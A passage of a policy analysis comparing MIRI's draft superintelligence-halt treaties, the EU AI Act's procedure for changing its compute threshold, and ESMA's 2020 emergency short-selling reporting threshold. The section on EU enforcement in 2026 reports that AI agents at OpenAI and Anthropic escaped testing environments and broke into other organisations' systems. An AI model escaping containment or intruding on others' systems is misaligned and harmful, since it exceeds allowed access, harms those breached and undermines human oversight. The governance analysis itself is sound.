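| Keep an emergency tightening after thirty days | The old limit returns | The less cautious one |
| Raise a threshold permanently | The threshold stays where it is | The more cautious one |
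| Start a run above 10^22 FLOP | The run does not start | The more cautious one |
| Exempt a medical or safety project from the ban | The ban applies | The more cautious one |
| Pause a run that has started | The run continues | The less cautious one |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | No inspection takes place | The less cautious one |

The draft therefore makes it easy to block new permissions but hard to withdraw existing ones. This works if the initial thresholds are right, but in an emergency, by definition, someone thinks they are wrong.

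### Procedures for breaking a deadlock

Replacing the Director-General will not resolve a deadlock, because the two governments must agree on both recalls and appointments. The term lasts four years, and the draft provides for no acting head if they cannot agree on a successor, so a vacancy would leave nobody with the power to make an emergency change. Both governments must also agree on the budget, so either could deprive the technical body of money without vetoing any particular decision.

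A state that suspects another of breaking the rules can use the disputes procedure. This keeps the September draft's deadlines of 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues arrived at five days by halving the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and think it may still be too long. They are probably right, since the facility with 10,000 H100s could finish its run of 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due.

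If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, the case goes to the Council, which has no deadline. The Council can require extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block action on complaints against themselves. The same applies to challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host country must let them in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but a host on the Council can block that decision, so the deadlines work best against states without a seat.

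Evidence may do more than procedure to change a reluctant government's mind. The technical body can test any model trained within the limits, to judge whether the thresholds are still low enough. The results normally stay confidential, but it may publish details if the Director-General thinks this necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. A Director-General who expected a refusal after 30 days could publish alarming test results on day 10, which would make the refusal harder to defend. The government might try to veto the publication, but that veto would itself attract attention.

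Withdrawal requires twelve months' notice, which is far too long to settle a thirty-day dispute. A departing state must surrender or disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft doesn't suspend the state's rights during the notice period, so a departing Council member could keep vetoing changes for a year.

Scher and colleagues admit that a country might break out of the agreement and, because its data centres would still be running, train a dangerous model before others had time to react. If the chips had been destroyed instead, rebuilding the industry might take a decade. They list ways to make leaving harder, such as switches with which each government could permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. The draft contains none of these because they think it should use the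 least deterrence that might work. Either device would also let a cautious government enforce an emergency limit without attacking anybody, which is a stronger reason to include them than making it harder to leave.

### Acting alone

The November draft allows a state to take Protective Actions, the sabotage and military strikes that the September draft also allowed, but describes them as escalatory and a last resort. The state that acts must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China can each block an adverse finding about their own actions. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

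A dispute over an emergency limit could reach this point in a few steps. Suppose the United States wants a lower limit and China lets it lapse, though the roles could as easily be reversed. American inspectors then refuse to sign off on any Chinese run above the lapsed limit. China sees this as an attempt to impose a limit it has lawfully rejected, and starts a run without their signature.

The unsigned run breaches the article on training. Unless the technical body has authorised the run, it is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, under a rule kept from the September draft, and this can lead to Protective Actions. Because the run might finish within days, the United States could call the situation time-sensitive and skip sanctions. A disagreement about a number could therefore give the United States a legal argument for bombing a nuclear power's data centres.

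MIRI answers that the threat of force should make its use unnecessary. In its post about covert projects, MIRI imagines leaders telling other countries that they will destroy any AI infrastructure they cannot monitor, even if the target would regard this as grounds for military retaliation. The post calls the resulting inspections "verification at gunpoint". The threat might deter a state that also fears extinction, since it would understand why the threat was serious. A government that doubted the danger would be more likely to see the threat as a pretext for crippling its industry, and such a government is also the most likely to have let the emergency limit lapse.

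### Objections to the draft

Some critics have told MIRI that a halt would leave the authorities "flying blind". If nobody trains frontier models, nobody knows what a secret project could achieve, and the Director-General would have little basis for declaring an emergency. One proposed remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project that uses only as many chips as a covert one might have. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. The post compares it both to chasing a ghost off a cliff and to the simulated attacks that security teams run on their own systems, and leaves the choice to negotiators. If they want such a project, they would have to exempt it from the ban, and either government could veto the exemption.

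The lack of information is a serious problem because discoveries can take little computing power. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI needed less computing power than sixteen H100s provide. Monitoring chips would miss most work of that kind, so the agreement would have to rely on whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and interviews with researchers. MIRI concedes it has not yet found a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict.

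Others object that member states would cheat. MIRI replies that inspectors and intelligence agencies would find the vast majority of chips, but the MIRI author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, a number that should fall as the chips wear out. Even 10,000 of them could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 2.3 days if somebody gathered them in one place.

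A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's thresholds post argued that the plan should start from what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could do the training in about 27 hours, and no inspectorate could prevent that. MIRI concedes part of the point in the post, saying that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the figures and doubts that governments can reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100s. There must therefore be some level below which an emergency change would alter the law but have no practical effect. Neither the post nor the draft suggests what that level is, or what the Director-General should do on reaching it.

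The choice of two superpowers as the only decision-makers has prompted an alternative proposal. On LessWrong, eva b argues that most middle powers have an interest in jointly preventing anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would use export controls on AI hardware and software, and restrictions on importing AI services, to press other countries to join a verification system like MIRI's. Such a coalition could form while Washington and Beijing were still refusing to negotiate. It might also give other countries some leverage if the two governments later weakened the agreement together, though trade restrictions work too slowly to save an emergency limit within thirty days.

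*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that treaties based on inspection can hold. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme of about 40,000 people after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Western intelligence underestimated its size roughly tenfold until defectors came forward. When inspectors did establish that Syria had used chemical weapons, Russia vetoed action in the UN Security Council.

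These criticisms concern pause treaties in general, but the Syrian case applies more strongly to MIRI's Council, where an accused superpower could cast the veto itself rather than rely on an ally. The essay instead proposes moving most frontier computing into a few secure facilities under an international organisation and giving every participating state some means of halting dangerous work. A deadlock would then be more likely to end with the machines off. But a single government, acting on a mistaken fear or in bad faith, might stop work that all the others considered safe.

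## The EU AI Act and the power to move its threshold

In both of MIRI's drafts, a threshold change takes effect immediately but then needs votes to remain in force. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a change to the compute threshold normally takes effect after three to six months unless a large majority objects first.

The regulator is the European Commission, the EU's executive, acting through its AI Office. *Article 51* of the Act creates a class of models subject to stricter rules, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. A model falls into the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

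The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU, does not have to stop training when the model crosses the threshold, but it must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Under *Article 52*, it must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission is unconvinced. This arrangement is close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommend.

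### Changing the figure

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission judges when a change is necessary.

The procedure has four steps.

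1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. They advise but do not vote. It normally also publishes its draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which ministers represent the 27 national governments.
3. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three.
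4. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law.

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote parts of Article 97, which governs delegated acts, but kept this procedure for the threshold. It also kept the rule that the act can take effect before the three months are over if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. Otherwise, the act can take effect only after the three months, provided neither institution has objected.

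Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, with effect from the day after the decision is published. Revocation does not undo delegated acts already in force, so if members of Parliament came to regret a new threshold after the objection period, they could stop the Commission from changing it again but would need a new law to restore the old one. The Omnibus took almost eight months from proposal to adoption. If it is not revoked, the Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024, as in the original *Article 97*, and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it ends.

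The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and the Act gives it reasons to do either. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which keep improving. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. A threshold that only a few models crossed in 2023 will cover many ordinary ones a few years later, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has so far left the figure where legislators set it in 2024.

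### Who can stop a change

The EU's treaties set the voting rules. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. If 300 members vote to object, 200 vote against and the rest don't vote, the objection fails. The Council objects by qualified majority, which ordinarily means at least 55% of governments (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against the objection.

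Suppose the Commission responds to a discovery as large as the transformer by lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Every government objects except those of Germany (about 18.6% of the EU's population), Spain (10.9%), Poland (8.1%) and the Netherlands (4.0%). On Eurostat's figures for January 2025, the 23 objecting governments represent only 58% of the population, which is too little to block the change, so the new threshold becomes law.

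| Governments that refuse to object | Governments that object | Share of population objecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 25 | 66% | The change fails |
| Germany, Poland and Spain | 24 | 62% | The change fails |
| Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain | 23 | 58% | The change stands |
| The thirteen smallest states | 14 | 90% | The change stands |

The second row counts as a majority even though 62% is less than 65%, because the treaties require at least four governments to form a blocking minority. If only three hold out, the majority counts as reached whatever their population.

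The 55% rule may not apply. The treaties raise the share to 72%, or twenty governments, when the Council is not acting on a Commission proposal, and a delegated act that the Commission has already adopted is arguably not a proposal. A divided Council cannot stop the Commission under either rule, but the stricter one has no four-state requirement, so if it applies, the change in the second row would also stand.

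In the EU, opponents who stay away help a change to pass, whereas six absent members of MIRI's fifteen-member council could end an emergency change. But the EU rule gives the same protection to a change that loosens the threshold. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26 FLOP under pressure from industry, worried governments would have to win the same vote to stop it. The quality of the result depends on the Commission, much as it depends on the Director-General in MIRI's September draft.

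### The missing urgent procedure

Article 97 contains no urgent procedure for changing the threshold. Some other EU laws have one for their delegated acts. Under that procedure, the Commission adopts an act and explains why it is urgent, and the act takes effect without delay. It stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects, in which case the Commission must repeal it immediately.

The EU's 2013 regulation on agricultural markets has a clause of this kind. In August 2014, two weeks after Russia banned imports of European fruit, the Commission used it to fund emergency support for peach and nectarine growers. EU financial law instead gives the securities regulator temporary emergency powers of its own.

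Adding the agricultural clause to Article 97 would let the Commission lower the threshold within days. This power would be stronger than the one MIRI's Director-General has, because the change would last until Parliament or the Council objected. That seems tolerable for a threshold that only triggers duties to test and report, but it would be harder to defend for one that banned training.

The Commission can already change some related thresholds on its own, because they are set in its guidelines and not in the Act. While the guidelines were still being prepared, the law firm Pinsent Masons described one such threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of 10^25 FLOP would count as the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office assumed at the time that no existing modification was that large. The guidelines also explain which compute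 counts towards the total, such as whether to include compute used to generate synthetic training data. Counting more types of compute brings more models over the threshold without changing the figure in Article 51. However, guidelines do not bind the courts, so a provider could challenge the Commission's interpretation.

### Measuring compute, and proposals to replace it

Counting training compute is a practical problem as well as a legal one. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, commissioned outside studies on general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) announced six of them that October and said the work had informed its guidelines. One of the six, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), compares two ways of estimating training compute. It does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The parameter-based method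 uses a formula such as 6 × N × D. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved.

The choice of assumptions can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If 10,000 H100s train a model for 27 days at 40% of peak speed, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. At 45%, it is 1.05 × 10^25, just over. *Training compute thresholds* discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex model designs and the need for standard methods. Without such methods, a precise change to the threshold may matter less than how providers calculate their compute.

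Other studies in the series address factors besides compute. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another considers using a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it, as a criterion for systemic risk.

Recent criticism has focused more on the use of compute as a measure than on the threshold figure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that compute thresholds depart from the principle that law should be technology-neutral, and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect indicator for now, partly because providers must track it anyway, but asks for an optional test based on capabilities. ICFG, another think tank, would keep the present class and add a third tier to the Act for models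 with *severe* systemic risk. A new tier would probably need new legislation, since Article 51 lets the Commission amend thresholds and add benchmarks but does not mention creating classes. Legislators could have changed the figure in the Omnibus but did not.

### Designating a single model

Article 52 lets the Commission designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, without moving the threshold itself. The Commission can do this on its own initiative, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Neither Parliament nor the Council votes on designations, and designations do not expire. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal.

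A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. *Recital 163*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as a way to trigger follow-ups such as investigations.

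The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, require at least a simple majority of its members for an alert. A split panel therefore sends no alert, but the Commission can act without one. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It either starts using its powers of investigation and enforcement or closes the alert, and the panel has no vote on that decision.

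### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The Act's nearest equivalent to a stop order is in *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level
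- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request risk reduction, the mildest intervention against a dangerous model. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a recall, the most severe intervention. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

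The article refers to requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a stronger power over AI *systems* (the finished products built on models) when the same company or group makes both the system and the model. It can impose daily penalties until the company complies. No equivalent daily penalty applies to models, so a rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep its model on sale while the dispute continued.

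The larger gap is that none of the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model clearly lets it halt a training run in progress, because all three deal with the market. The Commission explains in its questions and answers that the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market. It could argue that it may demand safer training to reduce risk, because providers' duties cover systemic risks from a model's development. But such a demand would require an evaluation first, and a company training a model only for internal use might answer that it had placed nothing on the market.

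### The provider's right to be heard

The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, with the necessary adaptations. Under Article 18, an authority must state its reasons and give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

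The Act has no urgent procedure for moving the threshold, but it does have one for measures against a single provider. The Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model and hear its objections afterwards. The Act takes this procedure from a clause written for products such as toys and machinery, and no court has yet decided how the clause applies to AI models.

A provider can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, which requires the provider to show an arguable case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The EU courts can annul a fine or change its amount. A company that lost money through a mistaken withdrawal could seek compensation, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which is difficult when the regulator had wide discretion.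 Developers are still better protected than under MIRI's treaties, which give them no appeal.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It said beforehand that technical discussions with providers would remain its "first tool of choice", and that it might use formal powers where discussions were not enough.

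The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

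The first serious test came that summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

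The Commission has not carried out the threat against either company. In October it asked both for more information about the breaches. In early December a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or January. The spokesperson was speaking about those two companies and did not address designations or panel alerts.

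Part of the delay may come from doubt about the law. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

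### Does the threshold need to move faster?

If a method as good as the transformer were suddenly discovered, a company with 10,000 H100s running at half speed could use it to train a model of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold on the day of the discovery, the company could train 28 such models, one after another, in the three months before the change took effect.

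Gradual gains in training efficiency are easier to handle. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold becomes 1.3 times too high during a three-month wait and 1.7 times too high during a six-month one. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it becomes 1.8 and 3.2 times too high. The Commission could allow for this by choosing a threshold that will be right when it takes effect, or by adopting one delegated act that lowers the threshold in scheduled steps. Nothing in Article 51 obviously prevents such a schedule.

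Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the Commission need not wait for the threshold. It can designate each of the 28 models without a vote, and if a model matches the most advanced ones, its provider must already notify the Commission, however much compute was used to train it. A few large companies also build most of the models that matter, and the AI Office is already in contact with them.

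That reply is persuasive for models the Commission knows about. But a compute threshold is most useful for finding the others, because it makes developers come forward based on a number they can calculate. A developer below the threshold has to judge for itself whether its model matches the best in the world, and has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. The Commission can also be slow to learn of trouble at companies it already supervises. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

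The events of 2026 also suggest that a power that requires no vote is not necessarily quick to use. The Commission was still reading replies more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, longer than the basic objection period for a new threshold. This is only one case, however. A dispute over the law complicated it, and it did not depend on whether the models were above the threshold. The Commission might respond faster to a model that was plainly dangerous and already on sale.

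An urgent procedure for changing the threshold would therefore be useful, mainly for making unknown developers identify themselves after a sudden discovery. It would do little about a dangerous training run already under way. Even if the Commission could lower the threshold overnight, the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission and could keep training in the meantime.

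## The EU securities regulator's emergency change to a reporting threshold

The AI Act has no urgent procedure for changing its threshold, but EU financial law does. In March 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) halved a reporting threshold with immediate effect. It renewed the lower threshold three times and let it lapse after a year. The European Commission later made the lower threshold permanent through the ordinary procedure.

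The threshold concerned short selling. A short seller sells shares it does not own, usually after borrowing them, and profits if it buys them back at a lower price. Regulators want large short positions reported because heavy short selling can speed up a fall in prices and a build-up of positions may be an early sign of trouble.

Under the Short Selling Regulation (Regulation 236/2012), investors originally had to notify a national regulator when their net short position in a company reached 0.2% of its share capital, and again at each further 0.1%. At 0.5%, they also had to disclose the position publicly. For a company worth €10 billion, the 0.2% threshold was about €20 million.

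### The conditions in Article 28

In an emergency, Article 28 of the regulation lets ESMA ban or restrict short selling, or require investors to report or disclose short positions. Both powers only add restrictions, so ESMA cannot use the article to loosen a rule, whereas the Director-General could loosen one under MIRI's drafts.

ESMA may act only if two conditions hold. First, there must be a cross-border threat to the integrity or smooth working of financial markets, or to the stability of all or part of the EU's financial system. Second, national regulators must have either taken no action against the threat or not done enough to address it.

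ESMA must also consider how far the measure would reduce the threat or help regulators monitor it, whether traders could escape it by moving their business, and whether it would harm markets more than it helped them. The procedure is short:

1. ESMA consults the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It does not need the board's consent.
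2. It sends the national regulators its proposal and evidence at least 24 hours before the measure takes effect, or later if 24 hours' notice is impossible.
3. It publishes the measure, its duration and the supporting evidence on its website. The measure can take effect at that moment.
4. It reviews the measure at least every three months. A measure that ESMA does not renew within that time expires automatically.

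Each renewal must pass the same tests as the original decision. The article does not limit the number of renewals and, unlike some emergency laws, does not require a larger majority for each one.

ESMA's Board of Supervisors, whose voting members are the heads of the national regulators, makes the first decision and decides on any renewals. No other institution has to confirm these decisions. In MIRI's drafts, one official starts an emergency change and governments decide whether it lasts. The EU arrangement prevents a deadlock between two bodies, but the board that made the change also judges whether the emergency is over.

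### The decision of 16 March 2020

European shares lost about 30% of their value in the weeks after 20 February 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 13 March, Spain banned short selling in 69 shares and Italy in 85, both for one trading day. The following Monday, ESMA lowered the reporting threshold from 0.2% to 0.1% for three months, effective on publication (ESMA, 2020).

The decision addresses each test in Article 28. ESMA reasoned that national regulators' one-day bans could not deal with a continuing threat, and that no national regulator had lowered the reporting threshold. It argued that investors would have more paperwork but could still trade as before. The Systemic Risk Board raised no objection. ESMA left the 0.5% threshold for public disclosure unchanged and exempted market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares at all times.

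ESMA responded to a threat before damage had occurred. It stated in its decision that markets "have functioned orderly" despite the losses, and called the lower threshold a preliminary step that would help it judge whether stronger measures were necessary. Within two days, national regulators in Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain had taken stronger measures by restricting new short positions, and they kept the restrictions until 18 May.

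### Three renewals in a recovering market

| Date of decision | Large eurozone companies' shares | European bank shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | −30% | not given | Threshold lowered to 0.1% |
| 10 June 2020 | −13% | −30% | Renewed from 17 June |
| 16 September 2020 | −14% | −37% | Renewed from 18 September |
| 16 December 2020 | −8% | −22% | Renewed from 19 December |
| 15 March 2021 | "close to pre-pandemic levels" | not given | Lapsed after 19 March |

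The percentages are the changes since 20 February 2020 that ESMA reported in each decision. The description in the last row covers the main EU share indices.

ESMA's reasons changed as the figures improved. In June 2020, it cited the high price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, as evidence that markets were still in danger. By September those prices had fallen by 17% to 28%. In *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2020/1689* (2020), ESMA gave them less weight because the European Central Bank's expanded bond purchases had distorted them. It relied more on share prices and on an "apparent decoupling" of markets from the real economy, which meant that the recovery might not last.

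In December, after good news about vaccines, ESMA counted the cheaper swaps among the positive signs but still found a serious threat. It added that decoupling could mean prices rising without economic growth to support them, or falling too far on bad news. On that reading, either a rise or a fall in prices could support a renewal.

The emergency measure also helped to satisfy one of the conditions for its own renewal, the one about national regulators. ESMA noted in June that no national regulator had lowered its own threshold, "as they can rely on" ESMA's measure. ESMA also treated the end of the national bans as a reason to keep watching short sellers closely, although the bans had ended partly because markets had calmed.

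ESMA may have been right to renew the measure. Its explanation about the central bank is plausible, and the second wave of infections it had warned about in September arrived. But ESMA found a serious threat when markets were collapsing, flat and rising quickly, so the test in Article 28 did little to force an end to the measure.

The measure ended because ESMA decided on 15 March 2021 not to renew it (Central Bank of Ireland, 2021). In its press release, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *ESMA To Allow Decision On Reporting Of Net Short Position Of 0.1%* (2021), ESMA cited better growth forecasts, falling volatility and a decline in short positions, and concluded that conditions no longer resembled the emergency that the regulation required. The 0.2% threshold returned on 20 March.

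### Whether the lower threshold helped

Two months later, ESMA (2021) compared what regulators saw at 0.1% with what they would have seen at 0.2% in its *Opinion for the adjustment of the threshold set out in Article 5(2)*. Between March and June 2020, positions between 0.1% and 0.2% made up about 40% of all reported positions by number, and 23% to 33% by value. Among companies with reported short positions, only 15% to 20% had all their reported positions in this band, but they accounted for about half of the combined market value. Regulators would have had no reports about these companies under the old threshold.

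The agency's renewal decisions had given a much lower figure, 11% to 13%, apparently because they counted only shares whose combined short position fell within the band. By either measure the regulators learned something, with little added burden. ESMA estimated that fewer than 500 additional investors would have to report under a permanent 0.1% threshold, and called this an overestimate because it had counted some more than once. It found very little non-compliance.

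These findings come from ESMA, which made the change and was arguing for its return. They also measure the information collected rather than what regulators did with it. The opinion gives no example of a regulator that prevented a disorderly fall in prices, or decided against a ban, because of a position between 0.1% and 0.2%. ESMA does mention one practical use of the data, which made it easier to compare countries that had banned short selling with countries that had not.

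In the opinion, ESMA also admitted that emergency reporting "may come too late". Regulators receive detailed data only from the day the measure begins, so they can't see how positions built up beforehand. ESMA therefore concluded that the lower threshold should also apply in normal times.

### From temporary to permanent

ESMA sent its opinion to the Commission on 13 May 2021. It cited "particular urgency" as its reason for not holding a public consultation or carrying out a full cost-benefit analysis, even though it accepted in the same document that the conditions for an emergency measure were no longer met.

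The Commission made up for some of this. According to its explanatory memorandum, it opened the draft to public comment for four weeks that summer and consulted national experts. It adopted the change on 27 September as a delegated act, the same kind of instrument it would use to change the AI Act's threshold. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/27* (2021) cites among its reasons the need for stable rules and the growing number of small investors exposed to short squeezes, in which short sellers rush to buy shares back and drive the price up. Neither Parliament nor the Council of the EU objected, and the new threshold applied from 31 January 2022.

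The ordinary procedure therefore took 263 days from ESMA's opinion, and the old threshold applied for 317 days between the emergency measure and the permanent one. ESMA could probably have avoided this gap by sending its opinion earlier, because its main analysis used data that ended on 12 June 2020, eleven months before the opinion. If ESMA had sent the opinion in mid-June 2020 and the procedure had taken as long, the permanent threshold would have applied from early March 2021, before the emergency one lapsed.

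The temporary threshold also made a permanent one easier to justify. ESMA argued that keeping the threshold at 0.1% would cost investors almost nothing extra, partly because they had already built the monitoring systems to comply with it. This was true, but the same argument would support keeping almost any emergency rule once people had adapted to it.

### The British challenge

The Court of Justice had upheld the power before ESMA first used it to change the threshold. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, had asked the Court in May 2012 to annul Article 28. Its main objection was based on a 1958 judgment. In that case, the Italian steel company Meroni contested charges on scrap metal imposed by two Brussels bodies, which were using powers delegated by the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if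 a court can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate a discretion so wide that the recipient can make economic policy.

Britain argued that Article 28 fell on the wrong side of this line because whether a "threat" to markets exists is a matter of opinion, and a decision to ban short selling, or to exempt some traders from a ban, has large economic consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) summarises the complaint as one about a "very large measure of discretion of a political nature".

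Britain made three further arguments. *Romano*, a 1981 judgment, seemed to prevent agencies from making rules of general application. The EU treaties provide for giving rule-making powers to the Commission and do not mention agencies in that role. Finally, legislators had passed the regulation under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that harmonise national laws. Britain said this did not extend to giving an agency powers over individual traders.

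Niilo Jääskinen, the advocate general who advised the Court, accepted the argument about Article 114 and recommended annulment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013). The judges disagreed and dismissed the whole case on 22 January 2014.

On discretion, the Court found that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated" and open to review by the courts. It relied on the conditions already described: the cross-border threat, the failure of national regulators, the factors ESMA must weigh, the consultation and notice, and the review every three months, which made measures temporary. It also noted that the Commission could adopt more detailed criteria for what counts as a threat. On the other arguments, the Court held that the treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt general rules, that Article 28 belonged to a wider set of emergency powers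 requiring technical expertise, and that Article 114 could cover an EU-wide measure of last resort.

Lawyers drew different lessons from the ruling. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), a note from the chambers whose barristers represented Britain in the case, observes that the Court had to stress how narrow the power was in order to uphold it. Stanley writes in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets* that the judgment gave "unequivocal support" to an expansive view of the EU's powers. Both can be right, since the Court approved a new kind of power subject to a list of limits.

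Britain's argument about discretion is stronger after the 2020 renewals than it was in 2014. The written limits on ESMA were real, but it had great freedom to choose which indicators mattered. Court review is also slow. The British case took twenty months, so a three-month measure would usually expire before a judgment unless a judge agreed to suspend it.

### Lessons for compute thresholds

Meroni would not stop legislators from giving the AI Office an emergency power over the AI Act's threshold, because the office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Meroni would matter if the EU set up an independent AI regulator. The trigger in MIRI's drafts, that inaction poses a security risk, would then be hard to defend in court because it has no list of factors and no duty to publish reasons. Article 28 contains tested wording for both.

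A regulator that wanted to limit its own discretion could go further than Article 28 by naming its indicators in advance. For compute, these might include a measured fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. At each renewal, the regulator would have to report on the same indicators and explain why it had dropped any. Tracking such indicators is harder for AI than for finance, because share prices update every second, whereas the method Ho and colleagues tested took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress.

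ESMA's point about late data applies strongly to AI. If the Commission lowered the AI Act's threshold after a sudden discovery, it would have no record of what developers had already been doing with smaller models. A permanent duty to report training runs well below 10^25 FLOP, with no other obligations attached, would create that record. Short-selling law already sets a lower threshold for reporting to the regulator than for disclosing to the public.

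The precedent also shows how to treat activity that begins before a threshold changes and continues afterwards. Before the permanent threshold took effect, ESMA's *How to report the NSPs under the new reporting threshold of 0.1%* (2022) gave investors worked examples. Someone who had held a 0.13% position since before the change had to report it on the first day the new threshold applied, even if the position had not changed. A new compute threshold would need equally clear rules for training runs already under way and for existing models that fall between the old and new thresholds. MIRI's drafts do not provide such rules.

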